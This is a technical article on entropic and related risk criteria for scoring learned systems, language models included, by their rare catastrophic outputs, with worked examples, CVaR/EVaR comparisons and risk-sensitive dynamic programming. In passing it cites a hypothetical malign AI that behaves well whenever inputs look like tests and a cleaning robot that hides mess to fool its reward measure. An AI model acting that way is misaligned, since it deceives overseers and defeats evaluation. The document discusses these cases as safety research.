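# Exponential and entropic risk criteria for rare catastrophic outputs of learned systems

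## Why average cost can miss a rare catastrophe

An exponential (or entropic) risk criterion is a rule for scoring a system whose results depend partly on chance. It replaces the usual score, the average cost, with (1/λ) log E[exp(λC)], where C is the random cost, E is the average and λ is a positive number the designer picks. When λ is near zero, the score is close to the average cost, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst possible cost. Researchers have applied such criteria to sequential decisions since the early 1970s. These criteria matter for machine learning because a learned system can behave well nearly all the time and still, very rarely, do something terrible.

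A learned system takes an input, such as a user's question, and returns an output, such as an answer. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the output. Most policies of interest are random. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings, so the same question can get different answers. Each output has a cost, a number for how bad it is. (Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Training adjusts the policy to lower the average cost, taken over the inputs and the policy's randomness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this the risk-neutral criterion, since it ignores everything about the distribution of results except the mean.

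### What a small average can hide

Take a harm of cost 1 that occurs once in a million queries. It adds 0.000001 to the average cost. Over a billion queries it also happens about a thousand times. Volumes like that are real: Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, start from the fact that people query language models billions of times a day. They work out a smaller case, a million queries a day at the same probability, and get one harm a day. (One is the expected number. The chance of at least one harm on a given day is about 63 percent, and their footnote runs the two together.)

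Suppose training chooses between two policies. The careless policy has an ordinary cost of 0.200000 per query, but it also causes the one-in-a-million harm, which raises its average cost to 0.200001. The careful policy never causes the harm but is slightly less helpful, so its average cost is 0.200002. Training selects the careless policy because its average is lower.

Over a billion queries, the careless policy saves 2,000 units of ordinary cost and adds 1,000 units in harms. If a harm really is no worse than one unit of ordinary cost, the average correctly favors the careless policy. The problem is the cost assigned to each harm. If each harm had a cost of one million units, harms would add a full unit to the average cost per query, and nobody would overlook that.

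Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider a chemical plant that may explode. The natural reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to combine yield and an explosion that kills people in a single reward. They add that even a large penalty for explosions does not tell the designer how probable one still is. They instead maximise yield while keeping the probability of reaching an error state below a limit that the user sets.

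A more mundane obstacle is that the scores used in practice tend to have an upper limit. In the experiments of Angell and colleagues, an automated judge rates the harmfulness of answers at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If those ratings serve as costs, the worst possible answer has exactly four times the cost of a slightly bad one.

A one-in-a-million harm will be absent from 100,000 sampled outputs about nine times in ten, and then it adds nothing to the average that the training program computes, however large its penalty. Evaluation sets are smaller still. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries. Any criterion estimated from samples, including the exponential one, can miss a harm that is absent from the sample.

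The average is still enough for many uses, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has tried to specify exactly when. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. To formalize this, he lets ρ bound how much a single output can change expected utility, and lets k be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from an output. The goal is for the system's total utility after T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most the order of ρk√T.

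Ignoring constants, if ρ and k both equal 1, the permitted shortfall over a million decisions is about 1,000. That is a thousandth of a unit per decision, and the shortfall per decision keeps shrinking as the system runs. But if one output can do a million units of damage, the permitted shortfall rises to a billion. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless because, if each decision is worth about one unit, the permitted shortfall is a thousand times the value of everything the system has done.

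Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we will not accept it even once, which by definition puts it outside the low-stakes case. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. Retraining on fresh data bounds average performance, but single errors can still occur. Some oversight schemes come with a proof that the system is honest in all but a fraction ε of cases, and the agenda lists restricting what the system can do in the remaining cases as an open problem.

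### Why not minimise the worst case?

The opposite approach is to ignore probabilities and minimise the worst cost that can occur. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger that compares two policies by reward rather than cost. Leaving aside a term common to both, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn as little as 44, while the other always earns 310. The first policy is better by one point on average, but the second is better under the worst-case criterion, and most people would prefer it.

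The example works because the second policy has an acceptable worst case, which a language model's policy generally lacks. The last step in such a model turns a list of scores into probabilities for the next token (a chunk of text) by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. An exponential is never zero, so no token gets probability zero. Vieira and colleagues point out that every string of tokens therefore has some probability, including strings that cannot occur in the training data. They are concerned with a harmless defect, in which the model spreads a little probability over hundreds of ways of cutting a phrase like "Hello, world" into tokens, even though its tokenizer produces only one of them.

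If one policy produces a string of cost 1,000, such as working instructions for a weapon, with probability 10⁻⁴ and another produces it with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, both have a worst-case cost of at least 1,000. More generally, all policies that give every string some probability have the same worst-case cost, that of the costliest string, so the worst-case criterion can't distinguish between them. Geibel and Wysotzki found the same difficulty in a toy grid problem, where all policies shared one worst outcome.

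Vieira and colleagues force the probabilities of their misshapen strings to zero. This works because a short program can check exactly whether a string is the proper encoding of its text, but no such program exists for catastrophes. Many samplers also produce zeros by discarding the least likely tokens at each step, which can break the tie. The comparison then depends on whether any terrible string remains possible, and one that does counts in full however improbable it is.

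Milder versions of the worst-case criterion have their own problems. Heger proposed ignoring outcomes rarer than some level α. If α is one in a hundred thousand, the criterion ignores the one-in-a-million harm. Chris Gaskett tested a worst-case learner in a simulated world with a cliff and found it extremely pessimistic, then tried blending optimistic and worst-case estimates. García and Fernández report that an even blend was about as pessimistic as the original, though the agent did sometimes reach its goal. A blend may do even less for language models. If all policies have the same worst case, adding a fraction of the worst-case cost to the average raises every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

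We seem to need a score that still depends on the probability of a terrible output but grows more than proportionally with its cost. The exponential criterion has this form because it sums probability times exp(λ × cost) over all outputs.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

So far, "rare" has had two meanings. An assistant that always does harm on one input in a million, and never on the others, has the same average cost as one that does harm with probability one in a million on every input.

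The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an assistant that fails catastrophically on rare inputs. In its example, an AI engineer maps a project description x to a suggested action M(x), and a detector C flags catastrophic actions. The goal is to estimate the probability that C flags M(x) when x is drawn from some distribution of inputs, which is the only source of randomness. The Center suggests that such failures could come from a malign system that behaves well whenever the input looks like a test.

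Angell and colleagues hold the input fixed and study the randomness in the output. They show that repeating the same request can be enough to produce a harmful answer. With greedy decoding, which gives a single answer, one small Llama model answered 1.6 percent of harmful requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

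Jones and colleagues define a measure, the behaviour frequency, that distinguishes the two cases. They call the chance that an output sampled for a query shows the bad behaviour that query's elicitation probability. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the behaviour frequency is one in a million for the assistant with the fatal input and zero for the other. They also define the aggregate risk, which is the chance that n queries, with one output each, produce at least one harm. If the queries arrive independently, the aggregate risk is the same for both assistants, about 63 percent at a million queries.

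However, independence is an optimistic assumption for the fatal input, because someone who finds it can use it repeatedly. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may search harder than the developer's own testers did. When the risk is spread evenly, there is no such input for them to find.

The difference also affects what an exponential criterion penalises, depending on which randomness the E in the formula covers. Suppose one scores each input separately and then takes a plain average over inputs. For the assistant with the fatal input, nothing random remains once the input is given, so the score is 1 on that input and 0 on all the others, for any λ. The average is again 0.000001, the same as without the exponential. If one instead pools inputs and outputs into a single distribution before exponentiating, both assistants get the same, larger score.

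### When the cost is not given in advance

All of this has taken the cost as known. In practice it may be unsettled in at least four ways.

The scale of the costs is a free choice. Multiplying every cost by ten doesn't change which policy has the lowest average cost or the lowest worst-case cost. Under an exponential criterion, however, it affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying λ by ten, so a different policy may come out ahead. This is a problem when the costs are a judge's ratings, which have no natural unit as money does, so a rating of 0.75 need not be three times as bad as a rating of 0.25.

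The cost may also come from a learned model, which makes errors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans offices. Its designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but over many rounds of training it is only practical to measure whether the user looks happy on walking in. A policy may do well on this measure without doing the job, for instance by hiding the mess. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because a cost model will have been trained on few examples of them or none. The Alignment Research Center assumes a workable catastrophe detector for the sake of argument but concedes that nobody currently knows how to build one. If the cost model rates a catastrophic output as harmless, exponentiating that rating will not correct the error.

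There may also be several candidate costs and no agreement on which is right, because the people who judge outputs disagree or a single designer is unsure. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the system a probability distribution over reward functions under which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. The AISI agenda calls for the more cautious approach of bounding the unknown true reward above and below, tightly enough to rule out catastrophic actions. The two proposals can lead to different decisions about an output that is disastrous under one candidate and fine under the rest.

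Designers may learn a policy's true cost only after choosing it. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. A designer can penalise breaking vases, but the robot could do many other kinds of damage, and it may not be feasible to list them all beforehand. Christiano grants that the best decision can depend on facts that give no feedback for years. An opponent could cause more harm than chance would by examining the finished policy and picking out situations it handles badly.

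An exponential criterion can penalise a rare catastrophe when λ is large, because it measures more than variance. García and Fernández are sceptical of such criteria even when the cost is known. They argue that exponential criteria identify risk with the variance of the results, which makes them unsuitable wherever a policy can have low variance and high risk. They cite Geibel and Wysotzki, in whose grid problem a policy that headed straight for the error states had no more variance than one that headed straight for the goal. The objection would be serious if the exponential measured only variance, but the variance term comes from an expansion for small λ, and a harm of cost 1 and probability one in a million hardly registers until λ is large.

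## How the exponential criterion moves from average to worst case

As a function of the risk parameter λ, the entropic risk introduced above is

R(λ) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λC)],

where log is the natural logarithm. To compute it, multiply each cost by λ, exponentiate, take the average, then take the logarithm and divide by λ. The logarithm and the division undo the exponential and the multiplication, so the answer is in the same units as the cost. A cost that always equals 3 has an entropic risk of 3 at every λ.

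Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, derive the formula from utility theory as a certainty equivalent, which is the fixed amount that a person with exponential utility would find as good as the gamble. They add that authors use different sign conventions for the parameter, so a positive value can mean caution in one paper and risk-seeking in another.

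The reason to use an exponential rather than a square is that entropic risk rises by exactly c when every loss rises by c, whereas the root mean square generally does not. If a harm with loss 1 occurs with probability p = 10⁻⁶ and every other output has loss 0, the root mean square loss is 0.001. Adding 0.2 to every loss makes it 0.2000035, so the harm's contribution falls from 0.001 to 0.0000035, although the harm itself is unchanged. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, credit de Finetti with proving that the only certainty equivalents that rise by exactly c are those in the entropic family, which includes the plain average.

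For the one-in-a-million harm, exp(λC) equals exp(λ) with probability p and 1 otherwise, so

R(λ) = (1/λ) log(1 + p(exp(λ) − 1)).

| λ | Entropic risk | Mean plus (λ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000017 | 0.0000015 |
| 10 | 0.0022 | 0.0000060 |
| 13.8 | 0.050 | 0.0000079 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.000011 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.000026 |

### The limits at small and large λ

The last column of the table comes from an expansion for small λ. To second order, exp(λC) is 1 + λC + λ²C²/2, whose average is 1 + λE[C] + λ²E[C²]/2. Taking the logarithm with log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 and keeping terms up to λ² gives λE[C] + (λ²/2)(E[C²] − E[C]²). Dividing by λ gives the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, which approaches the mean as λ goes to zero.

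García and Fernández's objection that exponential criteria equate risk with variance is fair while this approximation holds. In the example, the approximation is tolerable at λ = 1, but at λ = 10 the true value is about 360 times larger than the approximate one. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) points out that the full series involves every moment of the cost, and for a rare harm the later terms matter most. At λ = 10, the variance term contributes five millionths, while the terms in λ⁸ and λ⁹ contribute about 276 millionths each. Two policies with the same mean and variance can therefore have very different entropic risks.

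For large λ, suppose the worst cost is M and occurs with probability p. The average of exp(λC) can't exceed exp(λM), and it is at least p exp(λM), the contribution of the worst outcome alone. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

M − log(1/p)/λ ≤ R(λ) ≤ M.

As λ grows, entropic risk never decreases, and it slowly approaches the worst cost that has nonzero probability. For the one-in-a-million harm, log(1/p) is 13.8, so the lower bound at λ = 50 is 1 − 13.8/50, or 0.72, which matches the table. Getting within one percent of the worst case takes a λ of nearly 1,400.

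### When a catastrophe starts to count

Let the harm cost M, with every other output still costing 0. The average of exp(λC) is then roughly 1 + p exp(λM), where the 1 comes from the ordinary outputs. The two parts are equal when p exp(λM) = 1, that is, when

λM = log(1/p).

Well below this point the risk is about p exp(λM)/λ, a tiny number. Well above it, the risk is about M − log(1/p)/λ, which is a sizeable share of M. This is why the values in the table climb so steeply around λ = 13.8. (If ordinary outputs have a fixed cost of their own, M is the excess over that cost.)

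The value of λM needed for a harm of size M to register in the score grows only with the logarithm of the harm's rarity. A one-in-a-million harm needs λM to reach about 13.8, and a one-in-a-billion harm needs 20.7, just half as much again. For a given λ, the rarest harm that registers has a probability of about exp(−λM). If a judge's worst rating is 1 and λ is 5, that probability is about one in 150, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe adds almost nothing to the score.

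The rule also shows how the criterion improves on minimising the worst case. The two policies discussed earlier have the same worst case, a string with harm 1,000, but one produces it with probability 10⁻⁴ and the other with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. With λ = 0.02, λM is 20, which is above log(10⁴) = 9.2 and far below log(10⁴⁰) = 92. If all other strings are harmless, the entropic risks are about 540 and 2 × 10⁻³⁰. With λ = 1, they are 991 and 908, so the criterion barely distinguishes the policies, much like minimising the worst case. The range of useful λ depends on both the size of the harm and the rates one wants to tell apart.

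"Counts" here means counts on the scale of the harm itself. A much smaller λ can change which policy is preferred when their ordinary costs are close. In the earlier example, the careful policy had an ordinary cost 0.000002 higher than the careless policy, but only the careless policy caused the one-in-a-million harm. If those ordinary costs are fixed, entropic risk favours the careful policy as soon as R(λ) for the harm exceeds 0.000002, which happens at λ ≈ 1.26. R(λ) is the largest increase in the cost of every query that the criterion would allow in order to eliminate the harm. It is about 0.002 per query at λ = 10 and 0.31 at λ = 20. If a designer finds 0.31 absurd for a one-in-a-million event, given what a unit of cost means, then λ = 20 is too large.

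### An adversary who changes the probabilities

Entropic risk has a second formula, which looks quite different. Let P be the distribution of outputs, and imagine an adversary who may replace it with any other distribution Q in order to raise the expected cost. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. Then

R(λ) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P)/λ }.

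The proof is short. Define the tilted distribution Q\* by multiplying each probability in P by exp(λC) and dividing by E[exp(λC)], so that the total is 1. Writing out the divergence of any Q from Q\* gives

KL(Q‖Q\*) = KL(Q‖P) − λE_Q[C] + log E[exp(λC)].

A KL divergence is never negative, so log E[exp(λC)] is at least λE_Q[C] − KL(Q‖P), with equality when Q is the tilted distribution. Dividing by λ gives the formula and shows that the tilted distribution is the adversary's best choice. (This adversary leaves the costs alone. An adversary who changes the costs themselves is a different opponent.)

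In the example, tilting changes the probability of the harm from p to p exp(λ)/(1 − p + p exp(λ)). At λ = 10 the adversary raises it from one in a million to 2.2 percent. The expected cost becomes 0.0216, and subtracting the penalty of 0.0194 gives the 0.0022 in the table. At λ = 13.8 the tilted probability is one half. At λ = 20 it is 99.8 percent, and subtracting the penalty of 0.69 gives 0.31.

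This gives another way to understand the log(1/p) rule. If the adversary makes the harm certain, the KL divergence is log(1/p) = 13.8 nats, so the adversary gains M and incurs a penalty of 13.8/λ. The gain exceeds the penalty once λM exceeds 13.8.

Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, bases a control method on a similar idea. His adversary picks a single disturbance instead of a whole distribution, and incurs a larger penalty for implausible ones. The resulting value is a lower bound on the entropic risk, but it is much easier to work with. In a simulation of a battery powering an uncertain load, planning against such disturbances made very bad outcomes less likely and hardly changed average performance.

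The dual formula also gives a bound that allows for errors in the probabilities. If the outputs follow Q instead of P, the true expected cost is at most R(λ) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. Suppose a developer believes that the harm has probability one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand. The KL divergence between these is only 0.006 nats. At λ = 10 the bound is 0.0028, which is above the true expected cost of 0.001. The expected cost under the developer's estimate is 0.000001.

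The gradient of R(λ) is the average gradient of the cost under the tilted weights, so training a model to minimise entropic risk over a fixed set of data uses the tilted distribution directly. Ramezani and Englard (2025), in *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching*, apply this to a generative model that learns to move random points towards data. The usual squared error makes the model average over conflicting directions, and tilting shifts the weight towards the rarer branches. They test it on synthetic data. For a one-in-a-million harm at λ = 20, a harmful example has 485 million times the weight of a harmless one.

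The adversary cannot make an output possible if P gives it probability zero. Multiplying zero by exp(λC) leaves it at zero, and any Q that gives the output positive probability has infinite KL divergence from P. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) show this in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* with a related measure, the entropic value at risk, which sets a fixed limit on the adversary's KL divergence from P. When they gave a disaster probability zero and raised its cost from 50 to 1,000, the measure did not change.

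If the zero is correct, that is the right answer. It is dangerous when P is estimated, because an estimate can easily assign zero probability to something that has not happened yet. To address this, Ganguly and Křetínský limit how far the adversary can move probability, using a distance between outcomes (the Wasserstein distance). Their version of the measure rose by 807.5 in the same test. However, it needs a sensible distance between an ordinary outcome and a disaster, which is easier to define for a drone than for a language model's answers.

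### Costs for which the criterion is infinite

If costs have an upper limit, E[exp(λC)] is always finite. Without a limit it may not be. Let X be normal with mean zero and variance σ², and let C = X²/2, the standard penalty in control engineering for missing a target under random noise. The density of X falls like exp(−x²/2σ²) while exp(λC) grows like exp(λx²/2), so their product dies away only if λσ² is below 1. In that case

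R(λ) = −log(1 − λσ²)/(2λ),

and for larger λ the risk is infinite.

With σ² = 1, the average cost is 0.5. The entropic risk is 0.69 at λ = 0.5, 1.28 at λ = 0.9 and 2.33 at λ = 0.99, and it is infinite for all λ ≥ 1. The finite values give little warning of this jump. Moehle uses the established term "neurotic breakdown" for the case where the controller is so averse to risk that every available policy has infinite risk. If some policies still have finite risk, the criterion may still be able to rank policies. At λ = 0.6, a policy with σ² = 1 has finite risk and one with σ² = 2 has infinite risk, so the criterion correctly prefers the first. At λ = 1.5, both have infinite risk and the criterion cannot rank them.

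Lowering λ fixes this problem for quadratic costs but not for heavy-tailed ones, and the log(1/p) rule explains why. The rule compares λx with log(1/p) for each cost x, where p is now the probability of a cost above x. When C = X²/2, log(1/p) grows roughly like x/σ², so a small enough λ keeps λx below it. If the probability of a cost above x is instead 1/x², for x above 1, then log(1/p) is 2 log x, and λx eventually exceeds it for any positive λ. With λ = 0.01 and x = 1,000, λx is 10 and log(1/p) is 13.8, but at x = 10,000 they are 100 and 18.4. The average cost is 2, yet the entropic risk is infinite at every positive λ. The same holds for any policy with a power-law tail, however mild, so the criterion cannot rank such policies.

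Limiting the adversary's KL budget doesn't help either when the tail is heavier than exponential, as with lognormal costs or power laws. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that some distributions at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original then have an infinite mean, because moving a little probability very far out adds almost nothing to the divergence. For a class of power-law models, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds that the worst-case probability of a cost above x falls only like 1/log x, so in the far tail squaring x just halves that probability.

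Capping the cost makes the entropic risk finite, but as Kruse and colleagues remark about truncating the model, the choice of level is always somewhat arbitrary. Here the cap almost entirely determines the result. If λ = 1 and the power-law cost above is capped at 1,000, the entropic risk is between 986 and 1,000, by the earlier lower bound. With a cap of 10,000, it is above 9,981. The average stays close to 2 in both cases. Judges' ratings have a built-in maximum, so they avoid the infinity, but that maximum is also somewhat arbitrary and largely determines the score.

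### Conditional value at risk and entropic value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the power law, it is finite without any cap and equals 20 at α = 1 percent. For the one-in-a-million harm, however, CVaR at the same α is only 0.0001, because the harm makes up one in ten thousand of the worst 1 percent of outputs. It reaches 1 only when α is reduced to one in a million, which requires the designer to know in advance how rare the catastrophe is.

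Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the entropic value at risk (EVaR) in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). EVaR is based on the Chernoff bound, under which the probability of a cost of at least x is at most exp(−λ(x − R(λ))). In the example, R(20) = 0.309 alone implies that the harm has a probability of at most about one in a million, while R(1) implies only that the probability is below 37 percent. Setting the bound equal to α and solving for x gives R(λ) + log(1/α)/λ, a level that the cost reaches with probability at most α. EVaR is the lowest such level over all positive λ.

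| Worst fraction α | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The large gap at α = 1 percent comes from how far the adversary may change the probabilities. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) gives the formulas side by side. Under CVaR, the adversary may multiply any probability by at most 1/α, here 100. EVaR instead limits the total KL divergence from the original distribution to log(1/α), or 4.6 nats, with no separate limit on any single probability. Within that total, the adversary can multiply the probability of the harm by about 380,000. Entropic risk sets no limit on the divergence but subtracts 1/λ per nat from the adversary's expected loss.

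Any distribution that satisfies the CVaR limit also satisfies the EVaR limit, because the average of log(Q/P) cannot exceed its maximum. CVaR therefore never exceeds EVaR at the same α. In *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, Pichler and Schlotter (2018) construct a family of measures between the two by replacing KL divergence with other divergences. One of these measures limits the average of (Q/P)² under P to 1/α, and it gives about 0.01 for the one-in-a-million harm at α = 1 percent.

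CVaR and EVaR are coherent, but entropic risk is not. Pichler and Schlotter list the four conditions for coherence, which go back to Artzner and colleagues in 1999. If one policy's cost is never higher than another's, its risk must not be higher either. Adding a fixed cost must raise the risk by that amount. The risk of a sum of costs must not exceed the sum of their risks. Multiplying the cost by a positive number must multiply the risk by the same number.

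Entropic risk meets the first two conditions and fails the others. Rescaling the cost, as noted earlier, acts like rescaling λ. At λ = 10, a harm of cost 1 has a risk of 0.0022, but a harm of cost 2 has a risk of 0.62, about 280 times as much. Two harms of cost 1 that always occur together make up one harm of cost 2, so the risk of the sum is far above the sum of the risks. (For independent costs the two are exactly equal.)

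In finance this looks like a defect, since a bank's risk should not depend on whether it reports in dollars or cents. It is less clearly a defect for catastrophes, because the case for an exponential criterion was that the penalty should grow more than proportionally with the cost, which the fourth condition forbids. Under a coherent measure, a harm with ten times the cost and one tenth of the probability can still get a larger penalty, but only because of how the measure treats the probability.

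EVaR gives heavy weight to very rare harms. For a harm of cost M and small probability p, it is roughly M × log(1/α)/log(1/p), which falls extremely slowly as p shrinks. In the earlier example of two policies and a string of cost 1,000, EVaR at α = 1 percent is about 574 when the string has probability 10⁻⁴, and still 52 when the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. A designer who used EVaR would therefore accept as much as 52 units of extra ordinary cost per query to avoid a string that will almost certainly never appear. Entropic risk at λ = 0.02 adds almost nothing for a string that rare, but only because someone chose λ with the size of the harm in mind.

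## Costs that add up over many steps and many copies

The examples so far mostly score a single output. A deployed system produces outputs in long sequences, often from many copies at once, and what matters then is the total cost. Entropic risk is easy to compute for a total of independent costs. If X and Y are independent, E[exp(λ(X + Y))] is the product of E[exp(λX)] and E[exp(λY)], and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

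R(X + Y) = R(X) + R(Y).

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of size 1. At λ = 10, each decision has an entropic risk of 0.0022. These risks add across independent decisions, so the whole run has an entropic risk of about 218. CVaR doesn't add this way. At α = 1 percent, each decision has a CVaR of 0.0001, and these sum to 10, but the CVaR of the whole run is about 1.5.

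### Which criteria add up

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, work out which other criteria have this property. They consider rules that assign a number to every bounded random quantity, depend only on its distribution, and give a constant its own value. They require that the number for a sum of independent quantities equal the sum of their numbers, and that if one quantity is never lower than another, its number is not lower either.

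The median meets the monotonicity condition but not the additivity condition, while the variance meets only the additivity condition. The mean plus half the variance, which approximates entropic risk when λ is 1 and costs are small, also fails the monotonicity condition. It assigns 17.5 to a cost that is equally likely to be 0 or 10, but only 10 to a cost that is always 10.

According to their theorem, the rules that meet both conditions are exactly the weighted averages of entropic risks at different values of λ. λ can be zero, which gives the average cost, infinite, which gives the worst case, or negative, which rewards gambling. Additivity therefore permits many rules besides a single entropic risk, including half the average plus half the worst case, which is much like the blend that Gaskett tried.

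The theorem depends on thin tails and independence. *Monotone Additive Statistics* extends it to some unbounded costs, such as normally distributed ones, but *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019) proves that the average is the only possible rule once heavy-tailed costs are included. The average is also the only possible rule if the values it assigns must add for costs that depend on each other. Mu and colleagues trace this result to de Finetti, and *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) contains a proof.

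### Planning one step at a time

If we also want to plan efficiently, we have to rule out blends. The standard method, dynamic programming, finds the best action in each possible state at the last step, then works backwards, using the scores of later states to choose earlier actions. This avoids comparing every complete plan, but it fails if the best action in a state depends on anything other than that state.

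Suppose a system in some state can either accept a certain cost of 5 or take a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. If each option is scored by half its average cost plus half its worst-case cost, the certain cost scores 5 and the gamble scores 5.5, so dynamic programming picks the certain cost. Now suppose the system reaches this state only half the time and otherwise incurs a cost of 10. The worst case of the whole plan is then 10 whichever option the system picks, and the plan scores 8.75 with the certain cost and 7.75 with the gamble. The best plan therefore takes the gamble in this state, because of the cost on a branch that the system did not take.

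Past costs can cause the same problem. Under the average squared cost, a certain cost of 5 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 8 (25 versus 32). If the system has already incurred a cost of 10, the coin flip is better (212 versus 225). An exponential avoids this because exp(λ(10 + C)) equals exp(10λ) × exp(λC), and the factor exp(10λ) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

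Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, the only continuous criteria that dynamic programming always optimises exactly are the average, the entropic risks, and criteria that rank policies the same way as one of these. A criterion is continuous here if a small change in the distribution of costs changes the score only slightly, which excludes the worst case. Keeping track of the full distribution of costs at each state, as some newer learning algorithms do, does not add any criteria to this list. One can still optimise CVaR by adding the running total of costs to the state, but Marthe and colleagues note that this takes much more computation in practice.

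The recursion for entropic risk is short to derive. Let c(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s, let s′ be the random next state, and let W(s) be the lowest achievable average of exp(λ × total future cost) starting from s. The current cost comes out of the average as a factor, and the system can choose its later actions separately for each s′. Hence

W(s) = min over a of exp(λc(s, a)) × E[W(s′)].

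Setting V(s) = (1/λ) log W(s) gives

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s′))] },

with V = 0 after the last step. Marthe and colleagues credit this equation to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). As λ goes to zero it becomes the ordinary equation for average cost.

The recursion does not need independent steps, because the state carries any dependence between them. In Osogami (2012), *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, a traveller's trip takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9. Otherwise traffic is busy and the trip takes between 20 and 80 minutes, with all times equally likely. At λ = 0.1 per minute, the busy case alone has an entropic risk of 62.1 minutes. Combining that with the 10-minute case gives 39.5 minutes, the same as a direct calculation from the full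 distribution of travel times. For the average over the worst half of outcomes, the direct calculation gives 18 minutes and the two-stage calculation gives 21.

Dependence can change the risk a great deal. Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 steps, again with a one-in-a-million chance of harm at each. At λ = 10, the risk is 2.2 if harms can recur independently, but 0.31 if the first harm ends the run, which caps the total cost at 1. The expected cost is about 0.001 in both cases.

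The exponential must also apply to the total cost. Osogami compares paying $1,000 today with a 4.75 percent chance of paying $1,000 every day for 20 days. The gamble costs $950 on average but may cost $20,000. If each day's payment is scored separately and the averages are added, no increasing penalty function can favour the certain payment, because the most that can be paid on any single day is $1,000. Entropic risk applied to the total, with λ = 0.0002 per dollar, is about $6,300 for the gamble and $1,000 for the certain payment.

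### What discounting does to late catastrophes

Designers of long-running systems usually discount costs, multiplying the cost C at step t by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1, so that an endless total stays finite. Discounting only shrinks late costs when the criterion is the average, but under entropic risk it also reduces the effective λ to λγᵗ, because the exponent contains λγᵗC. The risk of the discounted cost at λ is therefore γᵗ times the risk of the undiscounted cost at λγᵗ.

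With λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, the effective parameter at step 500 is 0.066. A one-in-a-million harm of cost 1 contributes 0.0022 at step 0 and about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at step 500. Ordinary discounting reduces the contribution by a factor of 150, and the loss of risk aversion reduces it by a further factor of about 2,100.

Under the log(1/p) rule, a one-in-a-million harm of cost M at step t noticeably raises the entropic risk only if λγᵗM exceeds 13.8. With λ = 10 and γ = 0.99, this holds for about 36 steps when the harm has cost 2 and about 495 steps when it has cost 200. Each tenfold increase in cost adds only 229 steps.

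Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study the case of finitely many states and actions. The optimal policy may change from step to step even if the state does not, but they show that some optimal policy always settles on a fixed rule after finitely many steps. That rule is also optimal for the average cost. If a designer optimises the discounted total exactly, the system can therefore end up no more cautious than a risk-neutral one, whatever the initial λ.

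Solving the problem again at each step with the original λ might restore the caution, but the new solution may contradict the old plan. Osogami gives an example with a yearly discount factor of 0.92 and λ = 0.001 per dollar. One contract carries a 30 percent chance of having to pay $1,000 in a year, and the other a 10 percent chance of having to pay $2,000 in two years. Today the later payment has the lower risk, $367 against $373. Just before the first year is up, with no new information, its risk is $425 and that of the earlier payment is just under $416. Using the reduced parameter of 0.00092 at that point would prevent the reversal, but the caution would still fade over time.

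The nested, or recursive, criterion keeps λ constant by applying the discount outside the logarithm:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (γ/λ) log E[exp(λV(s′))] }.

Mortensen and Talebi prove that a single fixed rule is then optimal at every step, so the reversal cannot occur. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn such a rule grows exponentially with λ/(1 − γ). *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows that this rate is achievable.

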